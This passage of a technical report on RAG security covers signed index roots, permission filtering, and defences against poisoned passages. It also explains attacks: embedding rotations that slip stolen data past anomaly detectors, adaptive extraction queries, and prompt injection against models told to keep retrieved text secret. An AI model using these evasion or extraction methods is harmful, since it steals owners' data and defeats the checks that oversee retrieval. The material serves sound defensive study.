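When the manual changes, the indexer recalculates the hashes above the changed passage and signs a new root. Hashing up from the old passage no longer produces the current root, so the restored backup fails the check. The application has to fetch the latest root from the indexer and reject any root older than, say, a day. Otherwise the host could return the old root along with the old passages.

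### Altered embeddings

A hash of the text doesn't protect the embedding, which determines whether the search finds the text. In the earlier example about paid leave, if someone swapped the embeddings of the correct passage and the canteen notice, the notice would score 0.96 and the correct passage 0.00, but every text hash would still match.

Wanger studied how altered embeddings can also be used to smuggle data out of an organisation. This is separate from the risk that someone recovers text from ordinary embeddings. The attacker is an engineer who can add documents to the index and read its backups. Security software scans documents leaving the company but can't interpret lists of numbers, so the engineer hides stolen data in the embeddings.

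Wanger describes six ways to do this: adding random noise to each embedding, rotating it, changing its length, shifting every embedding by the same amount, splitting the content across several embedding models, and combining these methods. He trained two standard anomaly detectors on clean embeddings and scored how well they separated clean from altered ones, on the same scale as the fluency filters, where 0.5 means guessing. These are one detector's scores on a set of 68 synthetic passages:

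| Embedding model | Small rotation | Change of length | Noise | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.50 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nomic | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Snowflake Arctic | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| MXBai | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Small rotations escaped detection on all five models, and the other detector did no better against them. A score below 0.5 means that the detector flagged clean embeddings more often than altered ones. The paper's scores contradict Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines*, which reported that detectors reliably catch changes of length. Noise and shifts also escaped detection on the Nomic model, and Wanger confirmed this on two public collections totaling more than 26,000 passages.

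In theory, rotation could hide 1,920 bytes in an embedding of 3,072 numbers, but a rotation that large would ruin the search. With real text, the detector's score rose to 0.92 for 256 hidden bytes and to 1.00 for 512. An attacker who knows the detector can better evade it. In a separate test, the detector scored 1.00 on ordinary noise but 0.00 on a change of the same maximum size that Wanger had tuned against it.

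Users would probably not notice the attack. When Wanger put 204 reworded questions to the index, the search ranked the right passage first for 82.8% of them, both before and after a small rotation.

VectorPin detects changes to an embedding without judging whether it looks unusual. Its record contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the embedding and the name of the embedding model, all under one signature. Any change to the embedding, however small, means it no longer matches its hash. Checking the model's name guards against the method that splits content across models. This protection follows from the design, so Wanger presents no benchmark for it. He works for ThirdKey, the security company behind both the attack toolkit and VectorPin, but VectorPin uses a standard hash function, SHA-256, and a standard signature method.

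Wanger surveyed seven widely used products for storing and searching embeddings, and none verified where an embedding came from or whether it had changed. An organisation would currently have to add such checks itself.

Checking an embedding's hash is harder when the index saves memory by storing only an approximation of the embedding. In Wanger's tests with the FAISS library, unaltered embeddings came back from heavily compressed indexes with a similarity of only 0.76 or 0.88 to the originals, so their hashes would not match. With such an index, the organisation would need to keep uncompressed copies to check against. The Qdrant database searched with compressed embeddings but still returned the originals.

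VectorPin's identifiers for the passage and the index are optional. Without them, someone could copy a passage, its embedding and its signed record into another index, where they would still pass the check. A confidential draft could then appear in a public support index with a valid signature.

### A host that leaves passages out

An index host can mislead the application by leaving out passages, even if it alters nothing. Suppose eight passages deal with error 47, three of them from the manual and five from a forum. If the host returns only the five from the forum, every signature and Merkle proof succeeds, because all five are in the index. Zhou and colleagues describe a plausible motive, which is to save computing costs by stopping the search early. *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) adds that a host might favour particular results.

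The application could check the selection by repeating the search. Many large indexes use a graph that links each passage to similar ones. The search starts from a fixed passage and keeps moving to linked passages that are closer to the question. In Zhou and colleagues' basic scheme, each hash at the bottom of the Merkle tree covers a passage's embedding and its list of links, so the host can't hide a link. The host sends every embedding it compared with the question, along with the Merkle proofs. The application then follows the same path and checks that it gets the same results.

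In a test with embeddings of 3,072 numbers, the proof for a single question was 77.61 MB. The embeddings themselves made up 93.1% of that, which is nearly 6,000 embeddings at four bytes per number. Zhou and colleagues replaced the embeddings in the proof with short cryptographic commitments, which let the application check the distances without receiving the numbers. Their method cut the total time per question by a factor of up to 6.6 compared with earlier methods.

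Avramov and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the application verify that the host ran the agreed search without revealing the rest of the index. On one million embeddings, the host produced a 16.5 kB proof in 0.8 seconds, and the client verified it in 40 milliseconds. With 100 million embeddings, producing the proof took 2.0 seconds. To keep the proof manageable, the host must stop the search after a fixed number of steps. In some tests, this reduced how often the search found the closest match by up to 0.8 percentage points.

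*VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives proofs for a simpler search that sorts passages into groups and compares the question with every passage in the closest groups. Avramov and colleagues argue that such searches are easier to prove but can miss a close match in a group the search didn't open. *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines verification with encryption to address a host that might also spy on the questions and documents.

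Not every answer needs a proof. At 0.8 seconds each, proofs for 10,000 questions a day would take the host more than two hours of computing time. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that produces a proof only when a client challenges a result it has already received. If a host tampered with 1% of its results and the client challenged 500 at random, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A host that tampered with a single answer would probably go undetected, so the application should always ask for proof when an answer concerns, for example, a payment.

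All these proofs compare a result with a particular index, so it matters who built that index. Avramov and colleagues let the host build it and publish a commitment to it, but they don't prove that the index is complete, so a host could leave out the manual before committing. Zhou and colleagues have the data owner build and sign the index, which prevents this but gives the owner more work.

### What a valid signature leaves open

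A valid signature does not show that a passage is true. Wanger notes that if an attacker changes a document before the indexer processes it, the indexer will still sign the changed version. If the indexer admits a forum post with a false reset procedure, the application can later prove only that the retrieved post is the one the indexer admitted.

Harmful text that gets past the admission checks, such as a hidden instruction, receives a signature like any other text. An attacker who gains control of the indexer or its private key can sign anything, and the only remedy is to withdraw the key and check everything signed with it.

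A signature also doesn't prove that a passage is up to date. The signed root shows that the passage is in the latest index, but that index may contain a manual that should have been withdrawn a year ago. The application could reject passages older than a set limit, but this would also exclude old instructions that are still correct.

Some designs therefore require the content to be judged before it is signed. According to *TrustRAG*, Andersen and colleagues' D-RAG (2025) groups documents into communities by subject, and experts in each field validate the data before it enters the index. D-RAG keeps its records on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties maintain together, so no single operator controls it. For a large index, the main burden would be the experts' time. If the dishwasher manufacturer's engineers spent one minute on each of its 700,000 reviews and forum passages, they would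 need more than 11,000 hours. The manufacturer is also the only owner of its index, so a shared ledger would give it little that a signed Merkle root wouldn't.

*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a similarly named system, dRAG, which instead uses a blockchain for the scores of sources. A central administrator could quietly raise the score of a favoured source, whereas in dRAG most of the computers in the network have to agree on each calculation. The blockchain protects the scores from tampering, but it can't correct a scoring method that rewards sources for copying each other.

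Xu and colleagues describe Proof-Carrying Answers, a 2025 protocol by Shukla and Joshi, as attaching cryptographic provenance to the whole path from the evidence to the answer. With the Merkle tree above, giving the reader proofs for an answer based on five passages would add at most 3,200 bytes, plus 64 bytes for the signature on the root. The reader could then confirm which passages the answer cites and that nobody had altered them, but would still have to judge whether the answer follows from them.

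## Enforcing each reader's permissions at retrieval

A valid signature shows that a passage is unchanged, but the application still has to decide whether the person asking may read it. Document systems make this decision by comparing the person's account with the file's access list, which names the people and groups who may read the file. If a technician tries to open a supplier's contract and the list includes neither the technician nor any of their groups, the system refuses.

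Indexing bypasses that check. The indexer signs in with an account that can read every folder so that it can copy all the files. The document system stores the access list separately from the text, so the parser doesn't extract it. Unless the indexer copies the list separately, the index holds a readable contract with no record of who may see it. The application then searches the index with its own rights on behalf of every reader, which makes it an ordinary confused deputy.

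Copying an access list correctly takes some work because a file may inherit its readers from a folder, a group may contain other groups, and someone may have made an exception for one person. The indexer has to work out who can read the file and attach the result to every passage cut from it.

### Where to keep the rules

Suppose the dishwasher manufacturer opens a second assistant to its own staff and 50 outside repair firms. The assistant uses a new index of one million passages from manuals, personnel files, supplier contracts and each repair firm's job records. Each repair firm is a tenant, a customer whose data must be kept separate from other customers' data on the same system. The figures for this index are invented.

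| Design | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate index for each tenant | A search can't return another tenant's passages, even if a developer forgets a filter | Shared passages need many copies, and readers within one tenant may still have different rights |
| Access lists copied into the metadata | One index serves everybody, with different rules for each passage | Every search must apply the filter, and the copied lists go out of date |
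| A live check with the source system | The answer reflects the access list as it stands now | Each candidate passage costs a request, and the assistant can't answer safely if the source system is down |

With separate indexes, the application must choose the index based on the reader's login, never on anything in the question. If each repair firm's index included the 40,000 manual passages, the 50 firms would need two million copies, twice the size of the whole original index. The manufacturer can avoid this by keeping one shared index for the manuals and a small private one for each firm, then searching both and merging the results.

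Departments are harder to separate because their rights overlap in many combinations. In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) studied three datasets with 64 to 87 roles, where a role is a set of rights that several people share. Giving each role its own index would have meant storing between 5.3 and 15.1 times the original data.

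*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (2024) describes the simplest form of the metadata design, in which the indexer stores the permitted roles with each document and the retriever searches only the documents that the reader's role allows.

### Filtering after the search

The easiest filter to add to an existing application runs after the search. The retriever fetches the top 20 passages, and the application deletes those the reader may not see. Suppose a technician may read 2% of the passages, and their permissions are unrelated to what they ask. On average, 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 passages survive. The chance that none survives is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the model receives no passages for about two out of three questions, even if the index holds a good answer that the technician may read.

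| Share of passages the reader may see | Average survivors from the top 20 | Chance that none survives | Candidates needed for an average of five survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | About 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 2 | 12% | 50 |
| 2% | 0.4 | 67% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 98% | 5,000 |

Averages understate how many candidates a search must fetch, because the number the reader is permitted to see varies from question to question. To have at least five permitted passages 95% of the time, the technician's search would have to fetch about 460 candidates.

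In practice, permission and relevance are usually related. A technician who asks about their own firm's jobs will mostly match passages they are allowed to read. An office worker who asks about next year's pay rise will mostly match restricted personnel files, and could lose all 20 results to the permission filter despite having access to half of the index.

Late filtering also moves restricted text out of the store. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences, cites a test by Namboothiri in which fetching text before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. A working filter keeps that text out of the prompt, but the application has already received it, and a log file or a bug in the filter could leak it.

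When the database applies the permission rule during the search, the application never receives the forbidden passages. The survey reports a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which database rules cut leaks between tenants from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The test doesn't rule out the original leak rate, because a system that still leaked on 0.2% of queries would show no leaks in 1,000 queries about 13.5% of the time. The better argument for the design is that it doesn't depend on each developer remembering to add a filter.

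### What filtering first does to approximate search

An exact search could skip every passage the reader may not see. The usual approximate search follows links between similar passages, which the software builds in advance for all readers. If a reader may see only 2% of the passages, removing the others also removes most of the links, so the search can get stuck far from the best permitted match.

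One remedy is to walk through everything but return only permitted passages. The search keeps a shortlist of the closest candidates it has found, and a shortlist full of forbidden passages has to grow to leave room for permitted ones. Han and colleagues calculate the growth as an inflation factor:

λ = passages in the index ÷ passages in the index that the reader may see

They estimate the cost of a search as:

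cost = a × log(N) + b × λ × s + c

Here N is the number of passages in the index, s is the normal length of the shortlist, and a, b and c are constants measured on the hardware. For a reader who may see 2% of the data, λ is 50, so a shortlist of 100 grows to 5,000 and that part of the search takes 50 times as much work. For readers who may see more than 80% of the data, λ stays close to 1, and for them Han and colleagues also search one general index and filter the results.

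They tested several methods on a million image embeddings, with access rules from a synthetic benchmark. The table gives the share of the ten closest permitted items that each method found. The figure for filtering after the search is for questions that lie outside the data the role may see.

| Method | Closest permitted items found |
|---|---|
| Search one index, then filter | 90–93% |
| Follow links only among permitted items (ACORN-1) | Below 40% |
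| Do the same with longer lists of links (ACORN-γ) | 94–97% |
| Group items by who may see them (Veda) | At least 99% |
| A separate index for each role | At least 99% |

Han and colleagues' method, Veda, sorts the data into blocks whose items have exactly the same permitted roles, so each reader can see a few whole blocks. Many blocks are too small to need their own index, so Veda copies some alongside others that the same roles use, until it reaches a storage limit, and merges others without using extra storage. With a limit of 1.1 times the original data, Veda was on average between 2.2 and 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, which builds extra indexes for the most common filters. A search used fewer than seven indexes on average. Merged blocks can contain items that some roles aren't allowed to see, so searches of those blocks still need a filter.

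When a reader may see only a few passages, the software can skip the links and compare the question with all of them. In these tests, that was faster for groups of fewer than about 3,000 items. A repair firm with 2,000 job records would therefore get an exact search with little delay. The researchers ran all the tests on a single Apple computer, so the results are only a rough guide to speeds on a server with many users.

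### Leaving the decision to a model

Some designs use a language model to decide what a reader may see, which helps when documents have no clean access lists. *ARBITER* (2025) uses a model to filter by role. According to a survey by Liu and colleagues, it was right on 85% of 389 queries and scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. The survey also reports that a filter for confidential projects caught only 74.35% of the cases it should have when questions left out the project's name.

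A riskier variant gives the model the restricted passages and tells it to keep them secret. Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) note in *SD-RAG* that most existing approaches overlook the risk of exposing access-controlled text to the model, and that models told to withhold information remain open to prompt injection. The safest way to protect a passage the reader must not see is to leave it out of the prompt. Even with permission filters, a hidden instruction in a permitted passage can make the model misuse the reader's own access rights.

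Chen, Tackman and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Access Control with Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use ordinary software to decide which passages a reader may see. Their system, which Xu and colleagues' review calls AC-RAG, stores passages in one database and each document's access rules in another. It searches the passages, checks the results against the rules, and gives the model only the permitted ones.

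The system was tested on 40 patient profiles written by GPT-4. One kind of user could read all of them and the other only three. When the restricted user asked for the symptoms of Mark Lee and Lisa Nguyen, the system gave Mark's and said that Lisa's required more access. The responses followed the access rules in all the reported tests. But the sample was small, and questions that name a patient tend to rank that patient's passages first, so the tests didn't show what happens when a restricted user asks a general question. Chen and Taipalus (2025) later moved to enforcing access through metadata in *Metadata-aware RAG for Enforcing Access Control and Metadata-based Filtering*.

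AC-RAG's refusal message can also reveal confidential information. When the restricted user asked about Lisa's treatment plan, the assistant replied that it had no access to the plan and suggested another user who did. This helps a nurse, but it implies that the plan exists, which can itself be confidential in a hospital. A safer assistant gives the same reply whether a document is missing or forbidden, though readers then can't tell whom to ask for access.

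### How long a revoked reader keeps access

A copied access list can go out of date as soon as it is copied. If the indexer copies the lists once a day, a reader whose access is revoked can still retrieve the document until the next run, which may be almost 24 hours away and is 12 hours away on average if revocations are spread evenly over the day. If the new lists take another three hours to reach the search, those figures become 27 and 15 hours.

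If 20 permissions are revoked a day and each keeps working for an average of 12 hours, the result is 240 hours of revoked access every day. Copying the permission lists every hour would cut this to 10 hours. These averages don't describe the worst case well, because an employee who has just been dismissed has more reason than most to query the application that first evening.

When someone leaves a group, the application can apply the change at once if it stores group names with the passages and looks up the reader's groups for each question. But when a file's owner removes a group from the file's access list, the indexer must update every passage from that file, sign those records again and issue a new signed root.

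Combining copied lists with a live check removes most of the remaining delay. The application uses the copied list to narrow the search, then checks permissions in the source system for the few passages it is about to use. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a similar step, which verifies permissions again before any text enters the prompt. If each request takes 20 milliseconds and the application sends them one after another, checking 250 candidates live would take five seconds, but checking only the final five would take a tenth of a second. The application should fetch a few spare passages in case some fail the check. A reader who has just gained access still has to wait for the next copy, which is inconvenient but does not expose anything.

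Restructured indexes make revoking access even harder. Han and colleagues argue that a change in access rights affects only a few of Veda's blocks, but they list updating the indexes after revocations as an unsolved problem.

### Links, summaries and caches

Some applications supplement the search with a knowledge graph, which records things such as parts, people and firms and the links between them. After the search finds a passage, the application follows links from it to collect related text. *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (Thornton, 2026) shows that this can cause leaks that an ordinary search would not.

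In the manufacturer's case, a technician might ask about a water pump. The search returns a page from the manual, which every reader may see. That page mentions a part number, the part number links to a supplier's contract, and the application adds the contract's prices to the prompt. If the application checked permissions only on the passages that the search returned, it would not block those prices. This can happen without anyone planting text, because manuals and contracts mention the same parts.

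Xu and colleagues describe Thornton's defence as checking permission at every step along the links. It needs accurate labels, and Liu and colleagues report that such defences remain vulnerable when 5–10% of the labels are wrong. Following links increases the effect of small error rates because one question can lead to many restricted passages. If 5% of restricted passages are wrongly labelled as open to the reader, and the links from one question lead to 20 restricted passages, at least one passes the check 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰).

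Building the graph can also create new text, because in many designs a model writes a short description of each person or thing from all the documents that mention it. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) attacked such systems on a collection of Enron emails. One system leaked 73.6% of the targeted entities and 74% of the relationships between them, while ordinary retrieval leaked a negligible share. The replies repeated much of the descriptions but little of the original emails, so a filter that compares answers with the source documents would miss most of the leak. On a set of healthcare conversations, the graph systems did not show a similar increase in leakage.

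Any text that a model derives from several passages should therefore be open only to people who may read all of them:

readers(new text) = readers(input 1) ∩ … ∩ readers(input n)

The symbol ∩ means the people on both lists. If engineers and managers may read a test report, but only managers and buyers may read the contract, then only managers may read a summary of both. This rule can leave a summary of many documents with almost no readers, so it is often better to write a separate summary for each group.

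A cache, which stores recent answers to avoid repeating the work, can also show readers text they aren't permitted to see. If the application looks up stored answers by the question alone, a technician who asks what a manager asked an hour earlier receives the manager's answer. The application should store the reader's permissions with each answer and reuse it only for someone with the same permissions. It should also drop stored answers when access changes. Otherwise, if it copies the access lists daily and keeps answers for 24 hours, a reader could still receive restricted answers up to 48 hours after losing access. In a long conversation, passages retrieved before a reader lost access may also remain in the prompt afterwards.

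### What leaks without a permission error

Information can leak even when every check works as designed. Someone may copy the embeddings, test whether a document is in the index, or ask many permitted questions.

**Recovering text from embeddings.** A model trained for the purpose can turn an embedding back into text close to the original, which researchers call embedding inversion. An attacker needs a copy of the stored embeddings, for instance from a backup. Ye, Guo and colleagues (2025) defend against this by encrypting the embeddings in a way that preserves the distances between them, so the search still works. Liu and colleagues report that this reduced the match between recovered and original text from 83 to 12 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 100. Whoever holds the store can still use the distances to tell which passages resemble each other.

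Adding noise to the embeddings is less satisfactory because, according to *SecureRAG*, it lowers accuracy and leaves them open to inversion. Deletion may not help immediately either. Liu and colleagues describe research in which embeddings marked as deleted stayed in the index, where an attacker could invert them until the index was rebuilt. A low recovery score doesn't always mean a strong defence. In one of that research's tests, on clinical notes, the attack scored only 0.009 out of 1 with no defence, because the attack model handled medical language poorly.

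**Testing for a document.** In membership inference, an attacker who already has a document tries to find out whether the index contains it. One method is to ask questions that only this document would answer. A document's presence in the index can be sensitive if, for example, the index covers patients with one disease. Liu and colleagues cite a defence by Abouelenein and Torki (2026) that uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change the results. The defence cut the accuracy of such a test from 70.22% to 53.60%, but it also reduced the system's accuracy on its normal task by 2.6%.

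Even when the system has no defense, the test gives weak evidence about a random person. If one candidate in 100 is in the index and the test is right 70% of the time for both people who are in it and people who aren't, a positive result raises the probability that a candidate is in the index from 1% to 2.3%. If the attacker already thinks the probability is 50%, a positive result raises it to 70%.

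A reader can also copy the index slowly through ordinary questions. *LeakDojo* (2026) describes the usual attacker as someone who knows nothing about the system's design and can only send a limited number of questions and read the answers. In *Connect the Dots* (2026), the attack builds a map of what it has found and uses the gaps to choose the next question. If the map of a troubleshooting collection shows a fault without a fix, the next question is about the fix.

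*LeakDojo* compared six extraction attacks on 14 models and found that leakage was roughly the product of how well the attacker's questions reach new passages and how well the attacker's instructions make the model repeat them. If the questions reach 60% of the passages and the model repeats half of what it receives, about 30% of the passages leak. Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more.

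Limiting the number of questions reduces the first factor. At five passages per answer, copying the manufacturer's 40,000 manual passages takes at least 8,000 questions. One account limited to 50 questions a day would need 160 days, but 50 accounts together would need just over three days. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole repair firm as well as to each technician.

Filters on the output address the second factor, with mixed results. Using 192 documents, Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any sequence of eight words or word fragments matching a protected source. Long verbatim copying fell to zero, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B (95% interval 37–61%) and 31.7% from a smaller model.

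*SEAL-Tag* combines evidence across a series of questions to limit what a reader can piece together. It is one of the few defences in Xu and colleagues' review that covers more than single questions. This threat has had little testing. Only 16 of the 118 papers in Liu and colleagues' survey consider an attacker who is an authorised user, and only 11 let the attacker adapt over several questions. A correct permission filter still limits the loss, because a repair firm can't extract another firm's records however many questions it asks.

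### What the data owner entrusts to the indexer

The data owner controls the original files, but protection of the indexed copies depends on the people and software that run the index. The owner can limit this reliance and test some of the protections.

| What the owner relies on the indexer to do | How the owner can limit or check it |
|---|---|
| Use its wide reading rights only to copy the agreed sources | Give it an account that can open only those folders, and review the account's log |
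| Copy the access lists correctly | Compare the readers of a random sample of passages with the originals |
| Apply revocations and deletions on time | Revoke a test account and time how long the assistant keeps answering from the files |
| Guard embeddings and backups as closely as text | Keep the encryption keys, and require a rebuild after sensitive deletions |
| Pass restrictions on to summaries and cached answers | Ask the same question as a permitted reader and then as a forbidden one |

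Testing for leaks between tenants takes many questions. *Securing the Agent* (2026) sets up three artificial tenants with 100 documents each on partly overlapping topics, then sends 300 questions aimed at another tenant's documents, such as a finance user asking for engineering files. It counts a leak if any forbidden passage comes back. Finding no leaks in 300 questions would not rule out a true rate of nearly 1%, because a system that leaked 1% of the time would still pass about one such test in twenty.

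None of these checks can prove that the indexer's staff haven't read the files, because they need the plain text to parse and embed it. The owner may keep a few documents, such as plans for a takeover or an employee's medical file, out of the index if they decide no assistant needs them.

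## Comparing retrieved passages before the model uses them

Passages that pass the permission filter may still be wrong or planted, and they may contradict each other. If the application puts them all into one prompt, the language model has to resolve the conflict, and the CorruptRAG experiments showed that a single well-worded false passage often determines the answer. The application can instead check the passages first, one at a time or against each other.

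### Filtering one passage at a time

The simplest filter drops passages whose similarity to the question falls below a set limit. It would keep the canteen notice out of an answer about leave, but it doesn't stop planted passages, because attackers write them to score high.

Many attackers copy the question into the planted text to raise its retrieval score. In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that drops any passage containing a near-copy of the question. The filter kept the success rates of three earlier attacks, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, below 12% on three benchmarks. It reduced accuracy only slightly because genuine passages seldom repeat a whole question. But the dishwasher manufacturer's help pages may well use customers' questions as headings, and the filter would drop those pages. An attacker can also evade the filter by leaving the question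 out. Filters for odd-sounding text work no better here than they do when documents are admitted to the index.

An entailment check uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Hold the start button for ten seconds to clear error 47" contradicts "Only an engineer can clear error 47". If the manufacturer's engineers keep a short list of confirmed facts, the application can drop any passage that contradicts the list. The check doesn't help with passages on subjects the list omits.

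Some designs that lack a list of trusted sources compare the passages with the answer. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation agent, a program that scores how far to trust each answer and the passages behind it. Its entailment check tests whether the answer follows from the passages. Used alone, this check found none of the tampered cases in the main test, which is unsurprising because an answer copied from a false passage follows from that passage. Contradiction scores didn't help either, because the natural language inference (NLI) model gave about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to passages on unrelated subjects.

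The agent therefore combines entailment with other evidence:

T = 0.4 × F + 0.35 × C + 0.25 × (1 − P)

Here F measures how well the passages support the answer, C measures how well the passages agree with each other, and P estimates the probability of poisoning from five signals, such as phrases meant to override instructions. The agent distrusts an answer when the score T falls below 0.5. Since P can lower T by at most 0.25, an answer with strong support could pass even when P is 0.9. Giri and colleagues therefore multiply T by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.6 as P rises from 0.7 to 1. In their example, P is 0.9, so T drops from 0.59 to 0.43 and the agent flags the answer.

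They tested four ways of altering a document, with about 15 altered documents among 100 cases each time:

| Alteration | Share detected |
|---|---|
| An added instruction | 100% |
| An added statement that contradicts the original | 53% |
| False qualifiers or hedges | 20% |
| Swapped names or numbers | 0% |

With the four kinds mixed, the agent judged 91 of 100 cases correctly. A program that trusted everything would have scored 85, because 85 cases were clean. The agent found six of the 15 altered cases and raised no false alarms. The true detection rate may be somewhat higher, because the test counted a miss even when the search never retrieved the altered document.

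The last row of the table matters most for a manual, where one changed digit can make a procedure dangerous. If someone changes a digit after the file is admitted, the hash in the provenance record reveals the change. Neither check catches a wrong digit that was in the file from the start.

### Removing groups of similar passages

When several planted passages target the same question, they all have to match it and support the same false answer, so their embeddings tend to lie close together. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in 900 cases drawn from three attacks and three benchmarks. In 896 of them, the planted passages lay closer to each other than to the genuine ones.

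GuardRAG uses this pattern as follows:

1. Retrieve ten passages instead of five. If two have a similarity of at least 0.98, keep only the higher-ranked one.
2. Measure the distance from each passage to its nearest neighbour, and sort these distances.
3. Find the largest jump in the sorted list, and take its midpoint as the limit for putting passages in the same group.
4. Score each group of three or more by its relevance to the question, its size and its tightness, and remove the group with the highest score.

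Suppose the sorted distances are 0.20, 0.21, 0.22, 0.22, 0.24, 0.55, 0.58, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.66. The largest jump is from 0.24 to 0.55, so the limit is the midpoint, about 0.40. The first five passages can form a group and the others stay separate. If the midpoint exceeds a preset cap, GuardRAG forms no groups and removes nothing.

With GuardRAG in place and five PoisonedRAG texts planted per question, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 0.8% on Natural Questions and 8.0% on MS-MARCO, averaged across six language models. GuardRAG wrongly removed 3%, 6% and 10% of the genuine passages, respectively. It needs no extra calls to a language model.

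GuardRAG removes only groups of at least three passages, so it keeps many honest passages but also misses attacks that plant only one or two. When a large enough group exists, GuardRAG removes a group whether or not anybody planted it. If three of the manufacturer's service bulletins describe the same reset in different words, they could form the tight, relevant group that scores highest, and removing them might leave only forum posts.

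The 2025 defence *TrustRAG*, which shares only its name with the blockchain design mentioned earlier, also removes tight groups. It groups the passages with K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of group centres, recalculates the centres and repeats. The language model then compares the remaining passages with its own knowledge, resolves conflicts and assesses the result.

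The clustering step works best against attackers who plant many passages, because a single planted passage has no others to form a tight group with. In tests without the self-assessment step, attacks succeeded 2–12% of the time at the higher poisoning rates but 19–32% when only a fifth of the passages were planted.

How much this approach hurts performance depends on whether the model already knows the answers. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a benchmark built on invented events so that a model can't answer from memory, and on HotpotQA, whose answers models may have learned in training. The test included no attacks.

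| Benchmark | Genuine passages that TrustRAG removed | Correct answers with ordinary retrieval | Correct answers with TrustRAG | Correct answers with no passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoQA | 91.48% | 29.13% | 5.79% | 3.28% |
| HotpotQA | 12.78% | 49.10% | 43.70% | 37.20% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed most of the benefit of having an index. Accuracy stayed between 4.32% and 12.62% as TrustRAG's grouping threshold varied from 0.10 to 0.99, so better tuning would not have fixed this. A manufacturer's unpublished repair procedures resemble NeoQA more than HotpotQA, because the model has never seen them. An organisation that tests such a defence on well-known questions will therefore underestimate how much accuracy it loses.

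### Answering from each passage separately

When all the retrieved passages are in a single prompt, one passage can discredit all the others. RobustRAG, the method Xiang, Wu and colleagues present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), prevents this by giving the model the question with one passage, or one small group of passages, at a time. Each time, the model answers or replies "I don't know", and the software then combines the answers. A planted passage can spoil only the answer from its own group.

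Suppose the application retrieves ten passages about error 47 and answers from each one separately. Seven passages support answer A, "hold the start button", one supports answer B, "replace the pump", and two give no answer. An attacker then replaces m of the passages that support A with passages that support B.

| Supporters of A replaced | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 | A wins |
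| 1 | 6 | 2 | A wins |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | A wins |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |

If an attacker replaces m of the seven passages that support A with passages that support B, which already has one vote, A wins as long as 7 − m exceeds 1 + m. A therefore still wins after two replacements, but three produce a tie. The attacker does better by supporting B, an honest mistake already in the index, than by inventing an answer C, because three passages for C would lose to A by four votes to three.

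An outsider usually adds passages instead of replacing chosen ones, and each addition pushes the lowest-ranked passage out of the top ten. If the two abstaining passages were at the bottom, three additions would push out both and perhaps one passage supporting A. A would still win six votes to four, and the attacker would need four additions to tie.

Counting is harder when answers are free text. "Hold start for ten seconds" and "press the start button for 10 s" mean the same but don't match as strings. RobustRAG's first way of combining them relies on keywords:

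1. List the informative words and phrases in each answer, counting each one only once per answer.
2. Keep the words that appear in enough of the answers.
3. Ask the model to answer the question from these words alone, without the passages.

Counting a word once per answer stops a planted passage from gaining weight by repeating it. But keywords leave out much of a longer answer, so Xiang and colleagues also offer a method that works while the model writes. At each step, the software runs the model with each passage separately and adds up the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. If the leading token is ahead by more than a set margin, it is added to the answer. Otherwise the software uses the token the model would write without any passages, which nobody can influence by planting text.

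### What RobustRAG guarantees

For each question, RobustRAG computes a guaranteed minimum score for the final answer when an attacker plants a stated number of passages, k′. The guarantee holds whatever those passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. Most other defences report only how often known attacks succeed, which gives little evidence about untried attacks.

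In a simple vote, the software counts the answers from the passages that the attacker can't push out. If the winner leads by more than k′ votes, k′ planted passages can't change the result. The proof for keywords follows the same reasoning. Suppose a word needs four votes and the attacker has two planted passages. Words with at least four votes from genuine passages always stay, and words with fewer than two can never reach four. The attacker can affect only whether words with two or three votes stay. The software tries every combination of these words, has the model answer each time, and records the worst answer. If there are more than 15 such words, and so more than 32,768 combinations, it reports no guarantee.

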